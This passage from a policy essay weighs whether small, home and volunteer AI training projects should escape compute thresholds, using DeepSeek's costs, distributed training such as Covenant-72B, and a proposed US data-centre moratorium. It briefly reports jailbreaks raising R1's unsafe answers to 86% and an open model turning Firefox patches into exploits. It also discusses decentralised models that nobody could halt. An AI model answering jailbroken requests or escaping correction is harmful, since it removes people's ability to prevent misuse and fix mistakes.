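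Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a similar problem for biological weapons. An attacker in their model must complete a chain of steps, and stronger actors are more likely to succeed at each. An attack therefore probably comes from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps, however, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

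An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose five strong groups each have a 90% chance of passing each step, 5,000 weak groups each have a 10% chance, and all of them try. With ten steps, the strong groups produce 1.7 successes on average and the weak ones practically none. With two steps, the strong groups produce about 4 and the weak ones 50. In AI, a published training method or a downloadable model removes steps, so an exemption that is safe while dangerous AI takes ten difficult steps to build may be reckless once it takes two.

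The risks are not independent either. Thousands of home projects may fine-tune the same open-weight model or copy the same method, so they could all share a flaw or all be free of it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the common method is harmless and a 10% chance that it gives each project a 1% risk a year. The average risk per project is still 0.1%, but the total risk for 5,000 projects is now about 10%. The last column of the table keeps the original assumptions, except that defenders stop 99 in every 100 catastrophes before they do serious damage.

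| Number of projects | Equal, independent risks | One method shared by all | Defenders stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 50 | 5% | 4% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 39% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10% | 5% |

Even in the two more hopeful columns, the bottom figures are alarming if the starting figure is anywhere near right, but nobody knows whether it is. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends when people find an affordable defence, and whether defensive technology can keep up is a separate dispute. The economist Robin Hanson doubts the underlying trend, that small groups are becoming more destructive. In a reply to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing this trend with guns, germs or hacking. He also warns against making policy around extreme and unlikely cases.

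Hanson's demand for data is fair, but attacks could have been rare either because few people want to commit them or because they are hard to carry out. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because it is technically difficult, and that plenty of people would attempt it if the means were widely available. If so, attacks would stay rare until they became easier to carry out, and AI might make them easier.

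Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, replied to the urn argument on LessWrong that a good project can lower the risk from all the others. One careful laboratory might find a way to make AI reliably safe and share it, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. He would prefer five projects of which two have solved the safety problem to one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter replied that companies rarely share commercially useful secrets with competitors. Davidson expects the benefit of more projects to far outweigh the added risk for the next few years, but grants that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

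His argument gives some support to small developers, because a convincing experiment on how AI goes wrong may not need a frontier project's budget, but it gives them no reason to train the most dangerous systems.

### Enforcement as a source of power

Acting on Bostrom's argument revives the fear of concentrated power. He says states would need real-time surveillance good enough to stop almost any individual, along with much stronger global governance, to protect the world from any cheap means of mass destruction. He also describes a milder approach for biology, in which governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers rather than let anyone buy a machine that does it. For AI, the equivalent would be to make everyone rent computing from a few approved companies, which would give those companies more control than they already have.

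Davidson and the commenter disagreed on LessWrong about whether strict regulation is itself a kind of centralisation. The commenter thought it was, because someone at the centre would decide who can train which models and how. Davidson uses the word only for a single project with sole control of the technology. His distinction is sound, because the power to refuse a licence does not give an official ownership of a superintelligent system. But it disappears if the government bans everyone else's frontier training and continues its own, since that would create the single project. Lawmakers who fear a coup should refuse the state this exception before they debate exemptions for hobbyists.

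The fear of concentrated power gives some support to an exemption. Inspectors can watch a few hundred large data centres without entering anyone's home. To catch everyone who trains a model on a gaming PC, the state would need to track graphics cards and monitor private computers, and a would-be dictator could use the same powers against opponents. Critics can raise the same worry about a worldwide treaty. Exempting small projects avoids giving officials those powers, but it leaves whatever risk the projects carry. That risk is low while a home computer can't train anything very dangerous, but it would rise as better methods made such training possible.

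## DeepSeek and capable models built on small budgets

Better methods have already made capable AI much cheaper to build, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its models to show by how much. The hedge fund High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in May 2023 and funded it when outside investors showed little interest. In January 2025 DeepSeek became famous for a model that rivalled leading American ones and had apparently cost less than $6 million to train. If that were the whole cost, thousands of companies and quite a few individuals could afford to do the same.

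### The $6 million model

The model, V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, needs far less computing than the model's full size suggests. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10^24 using a more detailed formula. Both figures are about a third of the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

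DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

DeepSeek then trained V3 further to produce R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The extra training was mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts this training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, about 5% of what V3 took. On a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%.

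Training Grok 4 cost nearly 90 times as much as training V3, by Epoch AI's estimate. But V3 took about 318 chip-years to train, so the 16-chip university cluster would need about 20 years to repeat the run, and a gaming PC would need 1,000 to 3,000 years.

### What the price left out

DeepSeek's own report says that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and test runs. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, compares the figure to one item on a product's bill of materials. A team spent several months developing one of DeepSeek's main inventions, which lets a model keep less data in memory while it reads a long text.

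Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. These are outsiders' estimates, and the two firms also used the chips for trading and for serving customers. Even so, V3's training used 1.6% of the computing that the 20,000 H800s and H100s could provide in a year.

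The price of R1 excludes the cost of V3 and of some failed experiments. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves and showed no meaningful gains on the competition problems. It got good results only after moving to models with at least 32 billion parameters.

A team that copies a published method can skip most of those failures. The $6 million is therefore a better guide to what the next team would have to spend than to what DeepSeek spent. Later projects support this. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, at about $2.75 million.

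DeepSeek would have counted as small under a threshold applied to individual models, but it had more than a thousand times the chips needed to reach a 16-chip facility threshold. A revenue test might also have missed it, because a hedge fund was paying for the work.

### The 2026 models

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in a large version called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. The table shows the rule of thumb applied to these and to other models from developers outside the largest companies. Swiss public institutions developed Apertus.

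| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |

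V4-Pro's estimated training compute is just below the European threshold, but the estimate covers only pre-training. If later training added 5%, as it did for R1, the total would pass 10^25. The rule of thumb isn't accurate to within 5%, so an outsider can't tell from these figures whether the model passes the threshold. At $2 a chip-hour, the pre-training would have cost a little under $14 million. That price assumes Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) reported that nobody outside DeepSeek knew how it had split the training between Nvidia and Huawei chips.

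For that money, DeepSeek got close to the frontier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Pro version scores marginally below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests, a lag of about three to six months. But test scores can overstate how useful a model is. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it. They rate two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, more highly, saying these can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic earns its money from.

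The same skills can do damage. Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release, which is well within a hobbyist's budget.

Open weights also come without the filters a company puts around its own service. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 questions about illegal, harmful or unethical matters, and R1 gave unsafe answers to 25% of them. With jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's training, it gave unsafe answers to 86%. The company's filter cut that share to 4%, but someone who downloads R1 doesn't have to use one. The test measured whether R1 would answer, not whether its answers would help anyone cause a disaster, and they may not have helped much. A more capable model that answered such questions as readily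 would be more dangerous.

### More capability from the same training compute

A developer can improve a model in at least four ways without using more training compute than before.

Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. V4-Flash took about three-quarters of V3's estimated compute, but its base model beat the base model of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Part of the gain comes from data, since V4-Flash was trained on more than twice as many tokens as V3. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four each year, and say that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the factor could be as high as ten.

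Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce 800,000 worked examples, then fine-tuned existing open-weight models of between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters on them. The 32-billion version scored 72.6% on the mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek instead trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored only 47%. The smallest distilled model scored 28.9% on the competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but 33.8% on graduate-level science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%.

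Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that such reuse of models can cut training compute by up to a factor of about ten, and they want regulators to account for that saving when applying a threshold. But somebody must first train the teacher model, and DeepSeek itself expects that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A small developer who relies on distillation therefore depends on models that a large developer has already trained.

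Pistillo and Villalobos say that fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's general capabilities rather than raising them much. They recommend counting it towards the American threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. R1 is an awkward case for that rule, since it doubled V3's score on the mathematics competition using about 5% of the chip time. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities a model already has. Its survey of costs includes DeepScaleR, a reasoning model built on one of DeepSeek's distilled models for about $4,500.

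The fourth way is to use more computation when the model answers. R1 solved 61.8% of a set of competition problems from 2024 and used an average of 8,793 tokens thinking about each. GPT-4o, which didn't reason at length, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised R1's score on the school competition from 79.8% to 86.7%, but raised GPT-4o's only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Extra computation evidently helps much more when the developer has trained the model to use it.

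Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model given 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer can usually match one trained with about 100 times more compute. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one counts the compute used to run a model. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it could make many attempts or reason for longer.

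This computing is cheap enough for small groups to rent. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In late 2026, one team ran AI agents for a month on a research project about virtual cells, which are computer models of living cells. The agents used 75 billion tokens from DeepSeek's models, nearly all of them text the models had already processed. At list prices, the tokens cost about $3,300, plus about $4,000 for chips, according to *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026).

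### A fixed threshold over three years

Suppose a legislature in 2024 set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it was worried about models trained with that much compute. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in later years to build an equally capable model. The middle column uses the nine-month doubling cited in the introduction, and the last column uses the fourfold annual rate that Patel and colleagues cite.

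| Year | Doubling every nine months | Fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 2027 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

The university cluster would have needed 50 years to train such a model in 2024. By 2027 it would need about three years at the slower rate and nine months at the faster one. The law would then no longer cover the kind of model it was written for. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2027 would be as capable as one trained with between 1.6 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

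Whether that matters depends on why the legislature chose the threshold. If it wanted to monitor whoever is at the frontier, it could leave the threshold alone or even raise it, because the leaders' training runs have also grown. If it wanted to keep unsupervised people from getting a particular capability, it would have to lower the threshold every year, and the rules would soon cover universities and small companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to plan for changing what the threshold measures as well as its level.

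### How far home computers lag

Most home users benefit from these gains by downloading a finished model. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, with the best models of any kind. The home models lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months. In July 2025, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science, about what OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

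Epoch AI had not updated its gaming-card figure by November 2026. Its newer measurements cover open-weight models of all sizes, including many far too big for a home computer. Epoch found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber skills in October 2026.

One forecast suggests that home users may now be further behind the frontier than the 2025 figure. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Ahmad Osman (2026), who promotes running AI on one's own hardware, expects that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 will run a model that matches GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of mid-2026. If GLM 5.2 was itself about four months behind the frontier, home users would reach that level nearly two years after the leading companies did.

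Even a two-year lag only delays the spread of a dangerous capability. Defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare for a new threat with better tools than the attackers have. But if frontier developers reach a capability and nobody finds a defence against it, a steady lag means home users will get it too, at a predictable time.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that Epoch's results show small developers catching up by themselves. An earlier estimate credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed individual improvements from small models to measure how much each contributed. Even counting other improvements from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain.

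Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of training, so large developers gained far more from the change than small ones.

Over 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain averages about 2.5-fold a year, close to the nine-month doubling used in the table. A hundredfold gain averages only 1.5-fold a year. At that slower rate, the model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in 2027, and training it on the university cluster would take 14 years rather than three. But the study ends in 2023, before anyone could distil a reasoning model like R1.

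Both findings can be true, because home users don't have to train the models they run. Large developers make the gains at scale, and some then openly release models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Stopping these open releases would greatly slow the spread of capable models to home users, whereas limiting home training would have little effect.

### A brain in a basement

All of this assumes that AI keeps improving along present lines. Judging by the human brain, a very different method could need much less hardware. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed several ways to estimate the brain's computing power and concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match what a brain does. That is roughly the rated speed of one H100. He was very unsure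 of the number, and warned that the software might be extremely hard to create.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, takes this further in a 2025 essay, *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*. The phrase refers to an old scenario in which a small team builds a superintelligence before the world notices. Byrnes expects somebody to find a simple learning method, closer to the brain's than to a language model's. He guesses that an AGI built that way could train from scratch and run at human speed on something like one gaming graphics card. Once the method shows any promise, he thinks the remaining work might take 30 person-years or less.

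Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so at Carlsmith's rate a person's brain has performed roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the age of 20. That is about a sixteenth of the European threshold and below the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to ban training. The university cluster could perform that much computation in about three years, but a gaming PC would need 160 to 500 years. Byrnes's guess can therefore be right only if the brain uses much less computing than Carlsmith estimates, or if the AI can learn from much less experience than a person does.

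The brain proves that efficient general intelligence is possible, but not that a few people can work out how to build it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain's starting design, and the calculation leaves that out. Goertzel's predictive coding, also inspired by the brain, is still unproven at scale.

Large developers would have two advantages even if Byrnes is right about the hardware. First, they could test more ideas in the search for the method. A laboratory with 20,000 chips can try thousands while a hobbyist tries a few, and DeepSeek's early failures with small models show that an idea can look useless until someone tests it on a bigger one. Researchers can still learn a lot from small models, which is why some of the bills of late 2026 cover research as well as training. Second, large developers could run more copies of the resulting AI. If one H100 could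 run one human-level AI, the Colossus 2 data centre could run about a million of them for its owner.

This reply should reassure people whose main worry is that a hobbyist will overtake the leading companies. It is much less reassuring for people who fear loss of control, because an AI in a basement could be dangerous without being the most powerful in the world. The large laboratories might also publish the method, or someone might leak it. A training limit set near today's frontier would then allow anyone with a modest cluster to use it.

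## Models trained by volunteers over the internet

People who own a few chips each can pool them to train one model. In October and November 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines in North America, Europe and Asia. In March 2026, another company, Covenant AI, described Covenant-72B, a model seven times that size. Anyone with suitable hardware could join its training without asking permission.

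### Training one model on scattered machines

In a data centre, many chips train identical copies of a model on different pieces of text. After every step, the chips average the changes their copies need, so that the copies stay identical. Machines in one building can exchange those changes at up to 3,200 gigabits a second. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 had connections of 0.5 to 4 gigabits a second (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model of DeepSeek V3's size with the data-centre method over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

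The remedy is to exchange changes less often. A method called DiLoCo works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for many steps on its own share of the data.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved and sends the difference to the others.
4. All the sites average the differences and apply the result, so they start the next round with identical models.

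In symbols,

new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − site's weights),

where α sets how far the shared model moves. For most of Covenant-72B's training α was 1, which makes the new model simply the average of the sites' copies, apart from losses in compression.

INTELLECT-1's sites trained for 100 steps between exchanges and rounded each number they sent from 32 bits to 8, which together cut the traffic by a factor of 400. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe much heavier compression. Their sites exchanged every 30 steps but sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. The message shrinks by a factor of

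(4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14) ≈ 146,

and exchanging once in 30 steps brings the total saving to about 4,400. Each site keeps most of what it didn't send and adds it to the next round.

Covenant's sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they lost little time to the slow connections. INTELLECT-1's machines spent 83% of their time training when they were spread across the world, and 96% when they were all in the United States.

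Averaging works less well as more sites join, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight hurt the model as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

### How good the models are

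The table applies the rule of thumb used for DeepSeek's models (6 × parameters × training tokens) to three models trained over the internet and three trained in data centres. Consilience is from Nous Research, another startup; K2 is from the open-source project LLM360; and LLaMA 2 is from Meta. The last column shows the scores Lidin and colleagues measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Guessing earns about 25%.

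| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10^25 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 0.6% | 32.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Centrally | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 0.8% | 41.7% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% | 67.1% |
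| K2 | Centrally | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.5% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Centrally | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8.4% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B took about a seventh of the training compute of DeepSeek V3 and a thousandth of Grok 4's. The 16-chip university cluster could repeat that training run in less than two and a half years and INTELLECT-1's in under four months. A gaming PC would need more than a century to train Covenant-72B, even if the model fitted in its memory.

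Covenant-72B roughly matches K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, two centrally trained models of about its size. It does slightly better than both on MMLU and slightly worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, where it scores 80.6% against K2's 82.9% and LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. But LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and the developers used different data, so we can't tell from these scores whether spreading the training across many locations made the model worse. Smaller experiments give better evidence. Lidin and colleagues trained small models on the same data with their own method and with an ordinary one, and the model trained with their method did better on some of the tests, including MMLU.

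The earlier attempts did less well. In Prime Intellect's own tests, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, between the 35.1% and 46.9% of Meta's first 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models, which were trained on the same number of tokens. On HellaSwag it scored below both. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on MMLU, evidently because its training recipe was poor.

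Reinforcement learning suits volunteers better, since most of the work is attempting problems, which each machine can do by itself. For INTELLECT-2, contributors downloaded the current model, had it attempt mathematics and programming problems, and uploaded the answers. A cluster that Prime Intellect trusted then used the answers to update the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contributors did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trusted cluster. They could use consumer graphics cards, so people at home could take part.

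INTELLECT-2 was only a small improvement on the model it started from, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 76.6% to 78.8%, but it barely changed the score on the 2025 competition and made the model slightly worse at following instructions. A later evaluation by other researchers found that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B.

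Prime Intellect's next model was much stronger. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 90.8% on the 2024 competition. But the company built it on a 106-billion-parameter base model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, and trained it centrally on up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips. Because no volunteers trained it, the model is better evidence for the value of open weights and a rented cluster than for democratic development.

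### How far pooled training could grow

Volunteer training has grown quickly from a tiny base. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computing power used in the largest volunteer runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, the largest volunteer runs would match frontier models in computing power in about five and a half years.

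Finding enough chips is likely to be harder than connecting them. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on hundreds of thousands of donated machines and peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. In 100 days, a network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European Union's threshold. That figure assumes no chip is idle while waiting for data. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for data centres, the total would be about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

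The limit may be higher for networks that pay contributors, as Bitcoin's does. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, so somebody would have to spend that money again on different chips. Epoch AI thinks volunteer networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

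At the pace Lidin and colleagues describe, Covenant's network would have taken about 80 days to process 1.1 trillion tokens and more than four years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A network that slow is a weak counterweight to the large companies, which can also adopt any improvement in the training method.

### Who designed, supplied and controlled the runs

The contributors supplied computing power and had little say over the models. Prime Intellect's researchers and their partners chose INTELLECT-1's design and data. Covenant AI's team and researchers from Mila, a Canadian institute, did the same for their model, and the team changed the training schedule partway through because fewer machines had joined than expected. Goertzel wants the members of his network to vote on such decisions, but neither team describes a vote.

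Very little of the hardware could have been in people's homes. Thirty sponsors provided INTELLECT-1's machines, including companies such as Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis and individuals known only by online names. At most 14 machines with eight H100s each ran at once, in up to eight data centres. Covenant asked each contributor for at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip rated at a little over twice the speed of an H100. Each Covenant contributor therefore had more computing power than the 16-chip university cluster.

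Training a large model excludes home users when each site must hold a complete copy. Covenant-72B's weights alone take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while an RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Pluralis, another startup, gives each machine only part of the model, and has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers this way. That model comes closer to being home-run than Covenant-72B, but it is about a tenth of the size.

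INTELLECT-1's sponsors donated their machines. Covenant's contributors earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency, so they were volunteers only in a loose sense. A program called a validator tested whether each contributor's update improved the model and chose up to 20 updates to use each round. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run. Anyone with access to an expensive server could compete for a place.

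Prime Intellect could have stopped INTELLECT-2 at any time, because it ran the cluster that updated the weights and the central program that handed out work. It is less clear who could have stopped Covenant-72B. Contributors could leave, but others were waiting to replace them. Cloudflare, an American company, ran the storage that the updates passed through and could presumably have closed the accounts.

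A quarrel in April 2026 raised the same question about Bittensor. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving and accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping control of it. Dare called the arrangement "decentralization theatre", The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended the payments that were the team's income. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reported that Steeves denied being able to suspend them. If Dare is right, one person could cut off a project's income, and contributors had less independence than the network promised. But a government couldn't stop those payments by giving Steeves an order if he is right that he doesn't control them.

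### Whom a rule would bind

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates machines in several places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" when it runs on a community's machines with no central coordinator. A law that regulates models can treat OpenAI as the developer however many sites it uses, but a law that regulates facilities above a certain number of megawatts might miss some of those sites. Governments are also interested in distributed training, and *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) studies it as a way to train frontier models on Europe's scattered chips.

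Many different owners supplied the hardware for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, but in each case a known company designed the model, started the run and published the result. A model threshold could apply to that company and count everyone's computing towards the total. Such companies are fairly easy to find. Kryś and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025, six startups in the field had raised about $145 million from investors.

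Holding the contributors responsible would be harder to justify. Covenant-72B had 70 contributors, so the average contributor did only a small share of the work, and none could know beforehand what the finished model would be able to do. Ordering one to stop would also have achieved little, because about 24 were active at a time and the validator used the work of about 17 of them.

Kryś and colleagues worry most about a network with no organiser. Its machines would coordinate directly, check each other's work and carry on when any of them failed. Nobody would be clearly accountable for the model or able to halt its training, and the same could be true when the model was run afterwards. They think an ordinary open-weight model is easier to restrain because running one on a large scale still takes specialised data-centre machines, which have owners.

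No project had gone that far by July 2025, but some developers want to. Jaghouar and colleagues wrote in the INTELLECT-2 report that they planned to replace their central program with a fully peer-to-peer system. People who fear concentrated power can see the lack of an off-switch as protection, since no government or rival could shut the model down. People who fear loss of control see it as the worst feature a model could have, because nobody could correct a mistake. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, but they think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve enough.

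In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) argues that regulations must be designed to detect and prevent illicit distributed training. Rahman recommends countermeasures including memory and compute thresholds for clusters.

Volunteer projects of the present size need no special exemption from the European threshold, because even Covenant-72B used less than a twentieth of the computing needed to reach it. If lawmakers want to protect these projects as they grow, the safest test is the total computing planned for the run, with any duty falling on whoever designs and launches it. The duty would have to apply before training starts, while there is still an organiser to hold responsible. Exempting each person who contributes only a small share would be a mistake, since with enough contributors the exemption could cover everyone involved in a frontier-scale run.

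## The proposed US halt to data centre building and Buterin's alternative

Lawmakers can also restrict data centres rather than the training done in them. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to data centre construction, probably the first member of Congress to do so, as Davidson reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied almost immediately that it would be better to prepare a way to switch off most of the world's AI computing in an emergency. Neither plan targets home computers, but the two would treat mid-sized clusters, from a university's 16 chips to a start-up's few thousand, very differently.

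### What the bill would stop

Sanders turned his call into a Senate bill in March 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban anyone in the United States from starting or continuing to build an AI data centre, or upgrading one, until Congress passed new laws on AI. The bill doesn't limit training, and finished data centres could run as before, so Colossus 2 could still perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

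A site counts as an AI data centre if it meets all three parts of the definition:

1. The buildings and equipment stand on one site, or on sites that are adjacent or "otherwise connected".
2. One entity owns or operates them, together with any company that controls it, belongs to it or shares its parent.
3. Either the site develops or runs AI models "at scale", or it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment typical of AI. That means racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts, or cooling that carries liquid to the hardware.

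The first two parts stop a company from escaping the halt by dividing a site on paper. Two 15-megawatt buildings on neighbouring plots would count as one 30-megawatt data centre, even if separate subsidiaries owned them. "Otherwise connected" is harder to apply. It might cover only buildings that share a power supply, or it might also cover buildings in different towns joined by a fibre cable. On the narrower reading, a company could build ten 19-megawatt sites in ten towns and use distributed training to make one model across all of them.

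The bill counts a building as a whole, however many firms rent space in it, so its limits on landlords also affect small tenants. A start-up with one rack in a 30-megawatt, liquid-cooled building could keep using it, but the owner couldn't upgrade the building. The bill doesn't define upgrading, so it is unclear whether the start-up could replace its old chips with new ones. The official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes a halt on "all new AI data center projects", but the bill also covers existing ones.

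The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met certain conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, give the public a share of the companies' wealth and include policies to prevent job losses. Data centres built afterwards could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could refuse them.

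The condition about approval could matter more to small developers than the halt, because it applies to "artificial intelligence products" and sets no minimum size. If Congress copied that wording into law, someone who fine-tuned an open-weight model at home and offered it for download might need federal permission. Congress could add an exemption when it wrote that law, but the bill doesn't ask for one.

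The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers to any country without comparable laws if they are meant for AI data centres or for training or running models at scale. Few if any countries have laws on all those subjects. A hobbyist abroad could presumably still buy an American graphics card, since the ban depends on the intended use. The Department of Energy could subpoena and inspect data centres and would publish quarterly reports on them, but the bill sets no fine for building one despite the halt.

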